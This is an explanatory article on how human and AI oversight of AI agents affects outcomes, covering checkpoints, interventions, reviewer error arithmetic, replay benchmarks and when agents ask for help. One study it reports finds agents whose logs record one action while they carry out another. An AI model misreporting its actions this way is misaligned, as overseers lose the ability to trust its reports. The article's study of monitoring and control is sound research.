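# How human oversight and correction affect the results of AI-assisted work

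## What counts as a human intervention, and what it is compared with

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by taking actions, such as editing files or filling in forms, rather than only giving advice. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Human oversight is the usual safeguard on that loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Whether oversight improves the work depends on what the person does and when, and researchers can measure its effect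 only by comparing the result with what would have happened without the person.

Suppose an accounts department gives an agent a month of supplier invoices to reconcile against purchase orders and payment records. In about thirty steps, the agent opens the files, extracts the vendor, date and amount from each invoice, standardises the vendor names, matches invoices to orders, computes adjustments, writes to the ledger and lists the discrepancies. These steps are conceptually simple, but they go wrong in small ways. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes an agent system for this kind of work and mentions vendor names that vary between documents, payments that span several periods, and invoice dates that differ from payment dates. Some extraction errors in that system produced tables with the right columns but missing values in critical fields, and the later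 matching steps would have run on those tables without any error message. An error like this is called a silent defect because the output still looks finished and passes the available checks.

### Where a person can act

The department can set limits before the agent starts. It might let the agent read the invoice folder freely, require approval before it posts a payment, and forbid it to delete ledger entries. Anthropic's products offer these three settings (always allow, needs approval, block) for each action. In what Anthropic calls Plan Mode, the agent then lists its intended steps, and the user edits or approves the whole list before the agent carries out any of them. The person can also confirm single steps, such as a proposal at step 22 to write off a £400 difference.

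Plan approval and step confirmation are both checkpoints, planned points at which work stops until a person has looked at it, but they catch different problems. Someone reviewing the plan can see that the agent intends to match on vendor name alone, which is a bad method, but can't foresee that it will misread an amount at step 9. Confirmation at every step could expose the misreading, though it would require thirty prompts, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

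Between checkpoints, the person can watch the run and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats interrupting and approving as separate ways to supervise, and also includes stops that the agent starts itself. For example, an agent filing travel receipts might reach a hotel charge above a cap it does not know and ask whether to fetch the expense policy. The person can also take over part of the work, such as matching difficult invoices by hand, and then hand the task back or finish it.

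The remaining option is to review the finished ledger. Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) describe nearly the same job in *Staying on Task*, where an agent works through a 20,000-line invoice export. If the final ledger is wrong, a score for the whole task cannot show whether the agent used the wrong vendor terms, miscalculated an adjustment, dropped an invoice, or made a slip that put every later decision on the wrong record. The authors recommend saving the output in chunks with stable row numbers, which would also give a human reviewer a place to start.

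Working developers use these opportunities very unevenly. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used coding agents several times a week. They sort the oversight work into four forms:

- A priori control means configuring and instructing the agent before giving it a task. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another participant mostly left the default settings alone.
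- Co-planning means drafting the plan with the agent and cutting the job into small, testable pieces. Some developers wrote the crux of the code by hand when the agent kept missing the point.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the run and stepping in when needed.
- Post hoc review means checking the output afterwards and correcting it.

The developers monitored the agent surprisingly little. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and they noticed trouble through rough cues such as an unusually long run. Steering an agent that had gone wrong mid-run also worked poorly. One developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

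Review took up most of the conversation, and the developers saved effort there too. They skimmed, assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and trusted the agent when they worked with libraries or languages they did not know. Each time they requested a fix, they had to reread the whole change because the agent might have altered something else. How closely they reviewed depended a good deal on the stakes. One participant, who was building demos, was happy to let the agent "run wild", while another read and approved every line of serious production code.

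Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, and twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. The participants' production tasks were also tiny, often finished within a minute, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this explains the lack of monitoring. That finding is therefore weak evidence about an agent that works on a ledger for hours. The four forms seem better supported, although their sequence partly reflects the interviewers' questions, which covered work before, during and after a run.

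### What makes an act an intervention

An intervention is any act by which a person changes, stops or redirects an AI system's work during or after a task. Limits that the department sets in advance and approvals that change nothing are therefore oversight but not interventions. Someone who only clicks "yes" thirty times has not intervened, even though the run may look closely supervised in a log.

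Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses the word more narrowly, for a temporary change to an automated process that then resumes. This excludes emergency stops and permanent reconfiguration. His ranking of interventions by mental effort also fits the invoice example. Rejecting a match takes the least effort, correcting it takes more, and loosening the matching tolerance for one batch because an exchange rate moved takes more still. Above that is varying the tolerance just to see how the agent's decisions would change. The narrow definition makes sense for designing an interface, but anyone measuring outcomes needs the broad one, because a run that someone stopped at step 12 and a ledger that someone repaired afterwards are also results.

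People also intervene when the agent has made no mistake. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with a browser agent, 400 runs in all. People stepped in to correct errors, break the agent out of loops, and deal with captchas and awkward menus. They also stepped in to add preferences they had left out of their instructions. Some, for example, had not thought to name a brand of toothpaste until they saw what the agent was doing. Counting these added preferences as agent errors makes the agent look worse than it was.

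Guo and colleagues also measured a handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more action. This helped distinguish users who made short, early corrections and returned control from users who stepped in late and finished the job themselves. When a person takes over late and keeps control, a good outcome is evidence about that person's skill at the task, but only weak evidence about the value of supervising an agent.

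### An old problem with taking over

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this case earlier for industrial plants and flight decks. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate every task they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of those that remain. The operator must also monitor the system and take over when it fails. But operators learn to run a plant by running it and lose the skill without practice, so a former expert who now only watches may handle the controls like a beginner.

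The operator also takes over at a bad moment, when something has probably gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly when the automation fails has no time to do this.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same irony applies to AI agents. The parallel is good but not exact, because an accountant who takes over a half-reconciled ledger at step 22 has time to work out what happened, which the plant operator lacked. Like the operator, though, she lacks the understanding of the case that she would have built up by doing the first 21 steps herself.

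Problems with human monitoring of automation include complacency and automation bias. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has been reliable so far. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports it in both novices and experts when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself.

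*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the 1990s, defines two sorts of error that automation bias can lead to. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it. For example, the agent flags a dozen invoices, the accountant checks only those, and a duplicate payment outside the list goes through. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output without checking it, or even despite contrary evidence. For example, the agent recommends payment and the accountant pays, although a purchase order for a lower amount is open on the same screen.

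### Outcomes and the three comparisons

Studies of supervised work measure several outcomes, and these can move in opposite directions. For a ledger, success is whether all of it is right, and quality is how much of it is right. Willette and colleagues found a large gap between the two when they had openly downloadable models transform long lists and tables, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or turned down. At the greatest length, the best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 55.4 per cent of records right on average but produced a fully correct document in only 17.1 per cent of cases, so the other documents would have needed repair.

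Time includes the person's hours as well as the agent's, and cost includes wages and computing. An accountant who rechecks every line may raise quality but use up all the time the agent saved. Harm needs its own measure because some mistakes are more serious than others. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which the system flags doubtful invoices for a person to review. It treats missing a faulty invoice as the costly error and bases 30 per cent of the score on the share of faulty invoices that the system flags.

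Whatever outcome it measures, a study needs three arms to isolate what the person contributed: a person working alone, the AI working alone, and a person working with the AI, all on the same tasks. Researchers can then compare the combined results with the person's alone to see whether the AI helped, and with the AI's alone to see whether the person helped.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design on different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each.

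| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Compared with the AI working alone (the middle column), adding people raised accuracy by 17 points on the birds and lowered it by 4 points on the hotel reviews. A company that cared only about accuracy would have done better to leave people out of the hotel review task. Without the middle column, the hotel reviews look like the greater success, because the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points there and by 9 points on the birds.

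Skitka's NASA report also lacks a condition in which the automated aid worked alone. In a simulated flight task, students with a monitoring aid responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.68. By design, the aid gave correct prompts on 88 of the events. A system that acted on those prompts automatically would have scored 88, so the students' net contribution was less than one event in a hundred.

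Most research on generative AI still cannot show whether a person made the AI's work worse, because it does not measure how the AI performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and only 171 of them, fewer than one in ten, came from experiments that did. Across the full set, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which they call human augmentation. On the 171, people with AI did not achieve human-AI synergy, which means beating both the person alone and the AI alone. They fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the 171 may not be typical, and the better of the two is a harder standard to beat than the AI alone.

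Leaving out the AI-alone arm is sometimes reasonable. Where law or safety forbids full automation, meaning that the AI system does the task from start to finish and nobody changes its output, the useful comparison is with an unaided person. The AI-alone arm is also awkward to run with agents. If an agent stops at step 22 to ask about the £400, the experimenter has to choose whether to approve everything automatically, tell the agent to use its best guess, or count the run as a failure. Each choice can give a different score for the AI alone, and so a different estimate of how much difference the accountant made.

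## When a check raises the chance of success and when it lowers it

A reviewer corrects some of the AI's wrong outputs and makes some of its right outputs wrong. Her catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that she notices and corrects. Her false correction rate, f, is the share of right outputs that she makes wrong.

Let a be the AI's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Of that share, a fraction 1 − f survives the review. The remaining share, 1 − a, was wrong, and the reviewer repairs a fraction c of it. So:

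accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting a gives the change she makes, (1 − a)c − af. Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c exceeds af.

Suppose the accountant checking the agent's invoices catches 40 per cent of its errors and introduces errors into 5 per cent of its correct entries. The table shows how her checks affect the results of four agents of different quality.

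| AI accuracy | Gain from repairs | Loss from false corrections | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 points | 3 points | 73% |
| 80% | 8 points | 4 points | 84% |
| 95% | 2 points | 4.75 points | 92.25% |
| 99% | 0.4 points | 4.95 points | 94.45% |

Her skill is the same in every row, but as the agent improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct entries to spoil. Her checks break even when the agent's accuracy is c/(c + f), which for her is 89 per cent. With the same catch rate, she would improve the 95 per cent agent's results only if she spoiled fewer than about 2 in 100 correct entries, and the 99 per cent agent's results only if she spoiled fewer than about 4 in 1,000.

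The same arithmetic applies when a language model revises its own answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) split self-correction into these two rates, and Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured them in openly downloadable models that reconsidered their answers without new information. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes/no questions about a text, repaired 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4 per cent of its right ones. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on arithmetic problems, also repaired 35.0 per cent but spoiled 19.1 per cent. Revision still raised the smaller model's accuracy by 25.5 points, because it had started at only 17 per cent. The larger model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points, because it had started at 89 per cent, just above its break-even point of about 87.

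The formula also helps explain the experiment in which people raised an AI's accuracy on bird images but lowered it on hotel reviews. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the people's catch rate, false correction rate or both must have differed, though we can't tell which from the overall accuracy figures alone.

The catch rate c and the false correction rate f may change as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so c may fall as errors become scarce. However, f may fall too, if people learn to leave a good system alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who misjudge how much their own information overlaps with the AI's. In this model, once the AI is capable enough, it does better alone than the person does with its help. But a person who combined the two sources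 perfectly would always add something. The problem at high accuracy is therefore that reviewers override the AI too readily, and the model does not imply that review must fail there.

### When one kind of error costs more

A missed error and a false correction rarely cost the same on invoices, although they have counted equally so far. Suppose a missed error costs £500, because the company pays a bill twice and never gets the money back, and a false correction costs £50, because a supplier has to chase a payment. The agent that is 95 per cent accurate makes 50 errors in 1,000 invoices. The accountant corrects 20 of them, which saves £10,000, and spoils about 48 correct entries, which costs about £2,400. Accuracy falls, but the company is about £7,600 better off before it pays for her time.

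If a false correction does λ times as much harm as a missed error, review reduces expected harm when (1 − a)c exceeds λaf, and the break-even accuracy becomes c/(c + λf). With λ at one tenth, as in this example, the break-even accuracy rises from 89 to nearly 99 per cent. With λ at 5, perhaps because the false correction permanently deletes a record, it drops to about 62 per cent.

The reviewer's time also affects when checking is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked drafts by another AI. The instructions set the time for a lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to an escaped error at 10 hours, so that checking every line was worthwhile once the error rate passed 4.5 per cent. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two close to that rate. This is evidence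 about a model following the figures in its prompt, and human reviewers may not do the same.

### Checks in a chain of steps

An agent works through a task in a series of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and the agent never repairs its own mistakes, the chance that all t steps succeed is p to the power t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from this model. If each step has a 97 per cent chance of success, a 20-step task succeeds 54 per cent of the time.

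A checkpoint after step 10 splits the run into two halves, each of which succeeds 74 per cent of the time. If the reviewer finds and repairs every error in the first half, the run fails only when the second half does, and overall success rises from 54 to 74 per cent. If she repairs half of the failed first halves, 87 per cent of runs enter the second half without errors (74 per cent plus half of the other 26). Overall success is then 87 per cent of 74 per cent, or 64 per cent.

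Those figures assume that she never spoils a good first half. If she spoils 5 per cent of them, 64 becomes 61 per cent, still well above 54. But give the same reviewer an agent whose steps succeed 99.5 per cent of the time. Without her it completes 90 per cent of runs, and with her 88 per cent. A chain has a break-even point too, and better steps push the agent past it. (How far apart to place several checkpoints is a separate problem.)

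Agents often correct their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents on computer and web tasks and marked 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps, though some recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps. They recovered from 54.8 per cent of errors on desktop-style tasks and 32.8 per cent on web tasks.

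A check is less valuable when an agent corrects some of its own mistakes, because the reviewer repairs some errors that the agent would have fixed anyway. If the agent in the example immediately fixed half of its mistakes, its steps would in effect succeed 98.5 per cent of the time. It would finish 74 per cent of runs unaided, and a perfect halfway check would raise that to 86 per cent. The gain is 12 points, compared with 19 in the simple model.

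The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full and trace each failure to its origin. The median fault entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and a failing output was 67 per cent of the run. A reviewer at the halfway point would often have seen a run that already contained a fault but had not yet visibly failed. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A halfway check could therefore do better than the independent-steps model predicts, provided that the reviewer tests the agent's beliefs against the evidence instead of waiting for a visible failure.

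Researchers disagree about whether the chance of an error stays constant during a run. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that it roughly does, which would mean that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. By 2026 he had concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that such a decline can appear merely because a test mixes hard and easy tasks, since agents fail the hard ones early and the easy ones remain. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with accuracy per step falling from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as a useful null model, not a confirmed law, which seems right. The figures of 54, 64 and 74 per cent illustrate how a check works in a chain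 and don't predict the results of any particular agent.

### Why logs of interventions mislead

Companies that run agents have plenty of records of people stepping in, but people mostly step in when work is already going badly. Comparing those runs with the runs where no one stepped in can therefore make useful help look harmful.

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 70 go smoothly without intervention, and 90 per cent of those succeed. The other 30 get into trouble, and a person steps in each time, which raises their chance of success from 20 per cent to 40. The log then shows 40 per cent success with an intervention and 90 per cent without, although the interventions doubled the chance of success in the troubled runs.

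In intensive care, doctors give some treatments mainly to sicker patients. If researchers adjust too little for how ill the patients were, such a treatment can appear useless or even dangerous. Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication, and Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated it for intensive care in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*

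There is good reason to expect the same bias with agents. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, people stepped in when the agent was stuck or looping, and the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) intervened mainly when a coding agent strayed from the task's intent, scope or direction. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions and read the 50 with the lowest success ratings. In one of the most common patterns, the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent had produced anything meaningful. A session that ends this way gets a low rating almost by definition, and the user may have been right to stop.

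The share of an agent's code that users keep is also an ambiguous measure of success. Users committed 65.0 per cent of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote practically all the code, compared with 55.9 per cent in sessions where they and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher figure could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

Late interventions can also be weak, which makes their effects even harder to judge from the log. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service in which workers took over chats after an algorithm had detected an upset customer. By then, the customer's mood may have been hard to change. But the workers also replied more slowly and wrote less than in other escalated chats, so a poor result could reflect the difficulty of the case, the worker's effort, or both.

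Running the same task with and without a supervisor can separate the harm that an intervention does from the trouble that prompted it. *Body and Soul* (2026) reports on a robot that attempted the same scenes both ways, with an AI model as the supervisor. The robot failed 48 scenes both with and without supervision, and the supervisor had intervened in 46 of them. In another 11 scenes the robot succeeded alone but failed under supervision, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. Three of those failed because a corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper shut. A log of the supervised runs would list both the 46 and the 11 as failed interventions, without showing that the robot had succeeded alone in the 11.

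### Replaying a run with one action changed

With software agents, an experimenter can make a closer comparison than two separate runs would allow. In a method called counterfactual replay, the experimenter restores the files, records and messages to their state just before a step, replaces the agent's action with a different one, and lets the agent continue.

A test of whether a correction helps needs a control, because agents choose their actions partly at random and a second try can succeed by luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed runs from the beginning and got the same failure only 68 per cent of the time. They then rebuilt each run from its log up to a suspicious step and intervened only there. One intervention repaired 20 per cent of the failures, while up to three fresh attempts at the whole task repaired at most 7 per cent.

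For the control, the experimenter restores the same moment, replays the agent's original action, and counts how often the agent now succeeds anyway. Without this control, corrections would look about equally effective in two set-ups tested in *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026). In one set-up for mathematics problems, a correction rescued 49.4 per cent of failed runs and the control rescued 42.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In a set-up called MetaGPT, the correction rescued 47.2 per cent and the control rescued 1.0 per cent.

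Correction also did some damage to MetaGPT runs that had been going to succeed, lowering their success rate from 98.0 per cent under the placebo to 91.7 per cent. With a catch rate of about 46 per cent and a false correction rate of about 6 per cent, the break-even accuracy, above which correction lowers overall success, would be 88 per cent. This estimate is rough because the false correction rate is based on only 50 successful runs.

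Canale and Soulis (2026) built a benchmark on this method in *ReplayRCA*. Its supervisors are all AI models, so its results don't directly measure how well people catch errors.

The agents work in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where they issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. To test a correction, the software restores the state before the chosen step, carries out one replacement action, and lets the same agent finish the task five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, again for five runs. Canale and Soulis call the success rate with the correction minus the success rate with the placebo "causal repair". If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the correction and one of five after the placebo, causal repair is 60 percentage points.

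In the after-the-fact test, 13 models each read 62 failed runs in full, knowing that they had failed, and named one step and a replacement action for it. The runs averaged 66 steps. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, but no difference between the models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The placebo, which replayed the agent's own action at a random step, led to success 27.7 per cent of the time. Without it, a supervisor that changed nothing could have been credited with those successes.

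In one run, corrections made one step apart had opposite effects. The agent had paid a customer's refunds correctly but sent an email that failed the final check. Seven models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one in five with the placebo. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash instead picked step 42 and changed a correct refund amount. After this false correction, the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes in five with the placebo, a drop of 60 percentage points.

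For the live test, Canale and Soulis added 25 runs that would have succeeded without intervention. Five models supervised the runs without knowing how they would end. Before each irreversible action, the supervising model either let it go ahead or replaced it, and it could intervene only once per run.

| Supervisor | Causal repair after the fact | Causal repair live, failing runs | Interventions in the 25 good runs |
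|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 3 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst at supervising live. On the same 62 failing runs, it scored 14.5 points lower as a supervisor than as a diagnoser, the only significant drop among the four models that took both tests. It tended to step in early, and 81 per cent of its interventions made the agent read a document or an order instead of redoing the pending action. The agent could still make the same mistake later. Explaining a failure and preventing one seem to be partly different skills, though the evidence is from one model in one simulated office.

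Needless interventions did almost no harm here, as most replaced one refund or email with another and the agent still finished the job. But the test pool also favoured supervisors, because 62 of its 87 runs were heading for failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved the outcome by 29.1 points per run, after deducting 5 points for each intervention. One of the agents, Qwen 3.8 Flash, completed 92 per cent of its late-delivery tasks at the first attempt. If Gemini supervised an agent that good and kept the same rates, the benefit would shrink to about 4 points per run. Even that estimate assumes that a better agent's failures are as easy to repair. Canale and Soulis tried to test this assumption, but in 210 attempts Qwen produced only three failures that recurred on fresh attempts, and in all three it mostly succeeded when they replayed its own action.

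## Choosing the moment to pause

There is little to correct if a reviewer checks the work too early, but waiting too long means having to undo a long stretch of it. Designers can plan checkpoints before the run starts, have the agent stop when it is unsure, or predict from past sessions when a person would want to step in.

### Planned checkpoints

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. When people checked only at the end, they usually went through the same cycle: they confirmed whether the final screen looked right, diagnosed a failure by reading the history from the first step, corrected the faulty step, and waited while the agent redid the work from there. Some agents let users take control at any time, but six of the eight participants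 said this left them unsure when to look.

The agents' logs were not always reliable. The most common error was that an agent logged one action but carried out another. In one travel booking, the log recorded a click on 4 July but the screenshot showed 9 July, so someone who read only the log would have approved the wrong date.

Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a model that finds the schedule with the lowest expected time. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i and will next look after step j. The expected time from there to a correct finish is:

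T[i, j] = confirm + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and the terms are as follows:

- "Confirm" is the time it takes to judge the result after step j.
- P is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is right, which is the product of their success probabilities. V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the task if the later checkpoints are as good as possible.
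- F(m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one.
- "Diagnose" is the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m one by one, "correct" is the time to tell the agent what to do differently, and "redo" is the time the agent takes to repeat steps m to j.
- V(m − 1) is the expected time to finish from the last good step before the error.

V at any step is the smallest value of T over all possible next checkpoints. A check always follows the last step, and once the person approves it, the remaining time is zero. The computer can therefore work backwards from the end and store the best next checkpoint for each starting point. This technique, called dynamic programming, avoids comparing every possible schedule in full.

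The paper's example has five steps, with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Correction time doesn't affect the comparison between schedules, because every error needs correcting under any schedule.

When only step 5 remains, the check costs 1 unit. The step is wrong 15 per cent of the time, in which case inspecting and redoing it costs 2 more units and the run returns to the end of step 4. The expected cost is therefore V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), or about 1.53 units. When steps 4 and 5 both remain, checking after each costs 3.06 units and checking once at the end costs 2.39, so in the model it is better to skip the check after step 4.

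Continuing the calculation back to the start puts checks after steps 2 and 5, which takes an expected 7.51 units, compared with 8.96 for checking after every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. The first check comes right after the two weakest steps. If it shows that step 2 was wrong, the run goes back to the end of step 1 and the next check moves to step 3.

More reliable agents need fewer checkpoints. In a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step had a 70 per cent or lower chance of success. At 99 per cent, it kept only the final check. When a cluster of steps in the middle was less reliable, the model concentrated the checks there. It spaced them further apart when confirming took longer, or when finding errors or redoing work became easier.

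To test the schedule on people, Zhou and colleagues had 48 participants supervise a simulated agent with preset speed and errors. Each participant did a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking-game task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with only a final check. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81 per cent) preferred them. Participants spent more time confirming, but diagnosis time fell by 17 per cent and redo time by 22 per cent.

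Checkpoints cut the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and by 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Every run in the comparison contained an error, which favours checkpoints. The shopping task had eight steps, each with an assumed 87.5 per cent chance of success, so about a third of such runs would contain no error, and in those the checks would only add time. Over a normal mix of runs, the saving is probably smaller than 13.54 per cent.

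Zhou and colleagues also simulated runs with random errors. Their schedule did better than schedules that placed checks at random, but only slightly better than the best random schedule, which used the same number of checks as theirs. When all steps are about equally reliable, as they were here, the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions.

The model assumes that a person who looks at a wrong result always sees that it is wrong and finds the first faulty step. In the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of the 40 trials. Two were hotel bookings, where it was debatable what counted as wrong because, for example, the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, from the cooking game, people saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked the original mistake because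 they expected the agent to correct itself later.

That is one trial in eight, and the rate among faulty runs could be higher, since some of the 40 may have contained no error. Forty trials are too few for a firm estimate, but even this rate would matter. In the five-step example, 68 per cent of first attempts contain an error, so a person who checked only the final result and missed one error in eight would approve a wrong result on the first check in about 9 per cent of runs.

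Missing an error at an intermediate checkpoint can do further harm. The model treats everything before an approved checkpoint as correct, so if the final result looks wrong, the person searches only the later steps and can't find the fault. The experiment is good evidence that checkpoints save time when people find the error, but it compared times, so it does not establish that the finished work is correct more often.

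The model also measures only time, so a wrong payment and a badly cropped photograph would count the same in it if both took ten seconds to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. The invoice agent would then stop before posting a payment, even if it almost never gets one wrong.

### Pauses when the agent is unsure

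A schedule for pausing is based on average error rates, so it cannot account for a particular invoice that matches two purchase orders equally well. The agent might notice the problem and ask, but it needs some rule for how much doubt justifies a question.

An influential rule for when to pause came from robotics. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. In the paper's method, KnowNo, a language model lists several possible next actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The robot keeps the options above a cut-off, acts if exactly one remains, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

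The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known answers. Suppose the target is 85 per cent success and there are 400 calibration scenarios. The software scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right action. It sorts the 400 scores and takes the 341st smallest, because 85 per cent of 401 is just under 341. If that score is 0.8, the robot will keep every action with a model probability of at least 0.2.

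If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its score is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. The right action therefore stays on the list in at least 341 of 401 cases, or 85 per cent. If the person always picks the right action when it is listed, the robot succeeds at least 85 per cent of the time. This figure is an average over possible calibration sets, so Ren and colleagues tighten the cut-off so that the guarantee holds for 99 per cent of those sets. For a task with several steps, they score the whole run by the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step.

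The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a poor model leaves more options on the list and the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, KnowNo needed help in 86 per cent of scenarios with GPT-3.5 and 67 per cent with Google's PaLM-2L, with about the same planning success.

Even with the better model, the robot often asked for help. It used conformal prediction to decide when to ask, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. In 50 trials of sorting toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, it completed 74 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked. It asked at 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials, so someone still had to stand by. With a simpler threshold rule that had the same planning success, it asked at 72 per cent of steps and in every trial.

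The guarantee fails if the person gives wrong answers. If the robot asks in two thirds of cases and the person chooses wrongly in a tenth of those, success can fall by nearly 7 percentage points. The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from the calibration cases. An invoice agent calibrated on last year's suppliers would have no guarantee for a new supplier with an unfamiliar layout. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, so the robot can still fail by misperceiving the scene or carrying out the action incorrectly. In the kitchen, the robot planned correctly 87 per cent of the time, above the 85 per cent target, but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks.

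Some newer methods ask the agent to report how uncertain it is. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to rate, from 0 to 1, how much the request leaves open. A rating of 0.5 means the agent would be guessing a preference that the user probably has but did not state. The agent must ask the user if its rating is above a set threshold. A self-reported score does not guarantee success unless someone calibrates it.

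### Whether agents know when to ask

KnowNo starts from a list of options, but an agent writing code or reconciling a ledger may not notice it has a choice to make. *ClarEval* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for code to "organize" a list. One model asked whether that meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Another asked side questions and took three turns to reach the sorting order. A third asked nothing and sorted by ID.

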